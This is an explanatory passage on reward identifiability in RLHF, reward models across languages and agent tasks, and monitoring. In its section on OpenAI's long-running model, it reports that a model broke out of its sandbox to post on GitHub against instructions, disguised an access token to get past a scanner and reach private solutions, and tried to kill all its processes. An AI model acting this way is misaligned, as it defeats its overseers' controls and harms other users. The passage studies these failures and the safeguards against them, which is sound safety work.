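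### Which rewards are interchangeable

The simulator example is a case of a general result. Skalse and colleagues, who also proved that comparisons determine returns up to a constant, work out which changes to a reward leave unlimited data the same. Their Theorem 3.8 covers raters who compare all possible fragments of behaviour, with Bradley-Terry noise of a known scale. These comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition (a state, an action and the next state), but they do not constrain the rewards of impossible transitions, such as a false report in the simulator.

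If raters compare only complete trajectories from the start (Theorem 3.9), transitions that the agent cannot reach are also free, and so is a change called potential shaping. Let g again be the discount factor for later rewards, and let Φ be any function of the state that has the same value at every starting state. Potential shaping adds

g · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Along a trajectory, each term cancels against the next, leaving only a constant from the starting state.

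Potential shaping leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment, as long as the discount factor g stays the same. Suppose g is 0.9, and shaping adds 90 for entering a certain state and subtracts 100 for leaving it one step later. The discounted total is 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. If the developer raises g to 0.95 so that the agent plans further ahead, the total becomes −5 and the agent avoids that state for no good reason. Comparisons of shorter fragments would have ruled out the shaped reward.

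Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to infer a reward from a person's behaviour instead of from her comparisons. Behaviour is less informative because it reveals only how much she values an action on average over its possible outcomes, so a learner can shift reward between those outcomes if the average stays the same. Two rewards rank all policies alike in one environment exactly when they differ only by some combination of such shifts, potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number.

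Two rewards that lead to the same policy in one setting can lead to different policies when the outcomes of actions change. In one of their examples, a robot on a slippery grid tries to go right and moves straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right, with equal probability. Suppose one reward pays 1 for each of these three moves. Another pays −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one, which also averages 1. Under both rewards, the corresponding moves to the left pay the opposite amounts. Nobody can tell from the robot's policy on the slippery grid which of the two rewards it has. If the grid stops being slippery, the robot always moves straight in the direction it chooses, so it goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

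Theorem 53 shows that if the dynamics differ at all, even slightly in a single state, some rewards that fit the observed behaviour equally well are as far apart in the new environment as the paper's measure of distance allows. This measure ignores the overall scale of rewards, and the theorem allows arbitrarily large rewards. If rewards are bounded, a slight change in dynamics does limited damage. For example, if rewards on the grid lie between −3 and 3 and the chance of a straight move rises by one percentage point, the average reward for trying to go right can fall from 1 to no lower than 0.94.

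The theorem also doesn't apply directly to RLHF, because comparisons can reveal more than behaviour does. A rater who sees where the robot actually went is indifferent between a straight and a diagonal move under the first reward, but picks the diagonal one 95% of the time under the second. Given unlimited comparisons and realizability, a change in how often familiar outcomes occur is therefore harmless by itself, and the danger comes from outcomes that used to be impossible. But if raters judge a command before it runs, their choices reflect only its average outcome, and RLHF has the same problem as inverse reinforcement learning.

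### Reward models in other languages

Benchmarks can show how reward models perform when the prompts change. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested four reward models and four language models prompted as judges. Each scored the same prompts and responses in 23 languages, using professional human translations. The evaluators often ranked more than 90% of pairs correctly but gave higher scores to responses in languages with less text online. With one cutoff score for all languages, the share of responses that passed could differ by more than 40 percentage points between languages. One reward model ranked 93% of pairs correctly in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but it accepted 23% of responses to safety prompts in English and 67% in Ukrainian.

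Such an offset isn't necessarily an error under the theorem, because comparing answers to the same prompt can't determine a constant added to all their scores. But a developer who uses the score as a safety filter relies on that constant.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues also suggest that a policy could earn more reward by switching languages. That depends on whether the offset comes from the prompt or the response. An offset from the prompt cancels and gives the policy no reason to switch. They translated the prompt and response together, so their results do not show which one the offset comes from.

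The obvious remedy, a separate cutoff for each language, depends on identifying the language correctly. When the researchers put Hindi content inside an English wrapper, a standard language detector labelled 44% of these prompts as English, and the acceptance rate rose from the intended 50% to 75%.

Rankings can get worse too. *mR3* (2025) reports that existing reward models do worse outside English and uses multilingual training data as a remedy. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), most judges of combined images and text did worst in Kazakh, and they tended to do best in English. A developer who adds a language therefore needs to check both rankings and score levels.

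Training can also change how likely a policy is to generate its own prompts. Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, measured the probability that a language model assigned to generating each of its training prompts, which they call the query distribution. During training on mathematics problems, a KL penalty on responses kept their KL divergence from the starting model to 0.06, but the query distribution's divergence reached 0.97. Replacing that penalty with one on prompts, and giving more weight to prompts that were likely under the starting model, raised average accuracy from 27.4% to 33.6%.

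This drift doesn't violate the theorem's assumption of fixed prompts, because the researchers kept the training prompts the same and only the model's probabilities for them changed. Changes in the prompts and changes in the model are harder to separate for an agent, whose later inputs include its own earlier messages and the results of its actions.

### Reward models on agent tasks

Agents differ from chatbots both in what they can do and in what users ask of them. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of agent trajectories. The two trajectories in each pair share a request and a set of tools, and the evaluator must pick the better one. The best evaluator, a language model prompted as a judge, averaged 70.0% across the task types, and the best conventional reward model averaged 69.2%.

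Scores vary widely around the averages. On 51 pairs about refusing unsafe requests, the six conventional reward models scored 49–59%, which is consistent with guessing for a sample of this size. GPT-5, used as a judge, scored 85% on those pairs but only 46% on the hardest multi-turn planning tasks.

Some of the errors resemble confusing a completed task with one reported as complete. When a request needed no tools, judges often preferred an agent that called some anyway over one that just answered. They also tended to give credit for retrying after an error, even when the agent repeated the exact call that had failed. An agent trained on such judgements could earn reward for useless tool calls. A chatbot without tools cannot make these calls, so comparisons of its answers cannot teach a reward model to penalize them.

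Accuracy also fell with input length. It was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens, but above 32,000 several evaluators did worse than chance. The drop was steepest for judges that read both trajectories at once. Conventional reward models, which score each trajectory separately, declined more smoothly. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found a similar pattern when language models judged individual steps. On the longest quarter of trajectories, their accuracy in finding the first error fell by 11–22 percentage points.

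These results do not measure how much the change from chat to agents lowers accuracy. Wang and colleagues chose wrong trajectories that are easy to mistake for right ones, so 70% here is not comparable with 90% on an easier chat benchmark. Their labels also come from panels of language models, although people who checked a sample agreed well with each other on which trajectory was better. A better test would use chat and agent pairs that human raters find equally difficult.

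### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what can happen when a system gets much more time to work. The company gave limited internal access to a model designed to work autonomously for very long periods, then observed failures that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

In one case, a model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. It had been told to post results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and submitted its result publicly. Earlier models had given up on that step. This one succeeded without any added tools because it kept trying, so an evaluation that stopped after half an hour would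 have missed the submission.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token to recover other systems' private solutions. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while its program was running. According to OpenAI, each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though the outcome would not be approved. A reward or filter that scores one action at a time can therefore miss the problem even if it scores each action correctly.

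OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

- It built new evaluations from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, which it had been worse at.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause a session and alert the user.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect and control.

OpenAI then reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, though OpenAI gives no detection rates, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of these, the model tried to kill every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. The rerun is good evidence that the safeguards work on failures like those already seen, but weaker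 evidence that they work on new ones.

The episode illustrates a change of setting but does not test an RLHF theorem. Developers train such systems on several kinds of reward, including automatic checks of whether an answer is correct. Zhou, Meng and colleagues distinguish these checks from human preferences. OpenAI does not say which part of the training made the model so persistent, or whether a reward model learned from comparisons contributed.

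### Varied data and monitoring

Developers don't have to rely on data from one setting. Skalse and colleagues suggest that combining data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity, since a reward must then fit the data from all of them. In the done-and-reported example, if 1% of comparisons involve a false report, a dataset would need only about 1,900 comparisons to include the 19 that separate the two rewards. Varied data also make it more likely that a new setting will resemble one already in the data.

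This works best when the developer knows which distinctions matter, and monitoring after release can reveal those that nobody anticipated. OpenAI argues that developers cannot anticipate every behaviour with a fixed set of evaluations, and that limited, monitored use allowed it to find these problems before expanding access. A larger trial is more likely to reveal a rare failure. If a failure occurs independently in one of every 1,000 sessions, it has a 39% chance of appearing at least once in a trial of 500 sessions and a 95% chance in a trial of 3,000. The monitor must also recognize the failure.

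Monitoring and varied data therefore narrow the gap but do not restore the theorem's assumption, because each new tool or longer time limit can make more outcomes possible. Monitoring may also detect a failure too late to undo it. OpenAI quickly closed the unauthorized GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.
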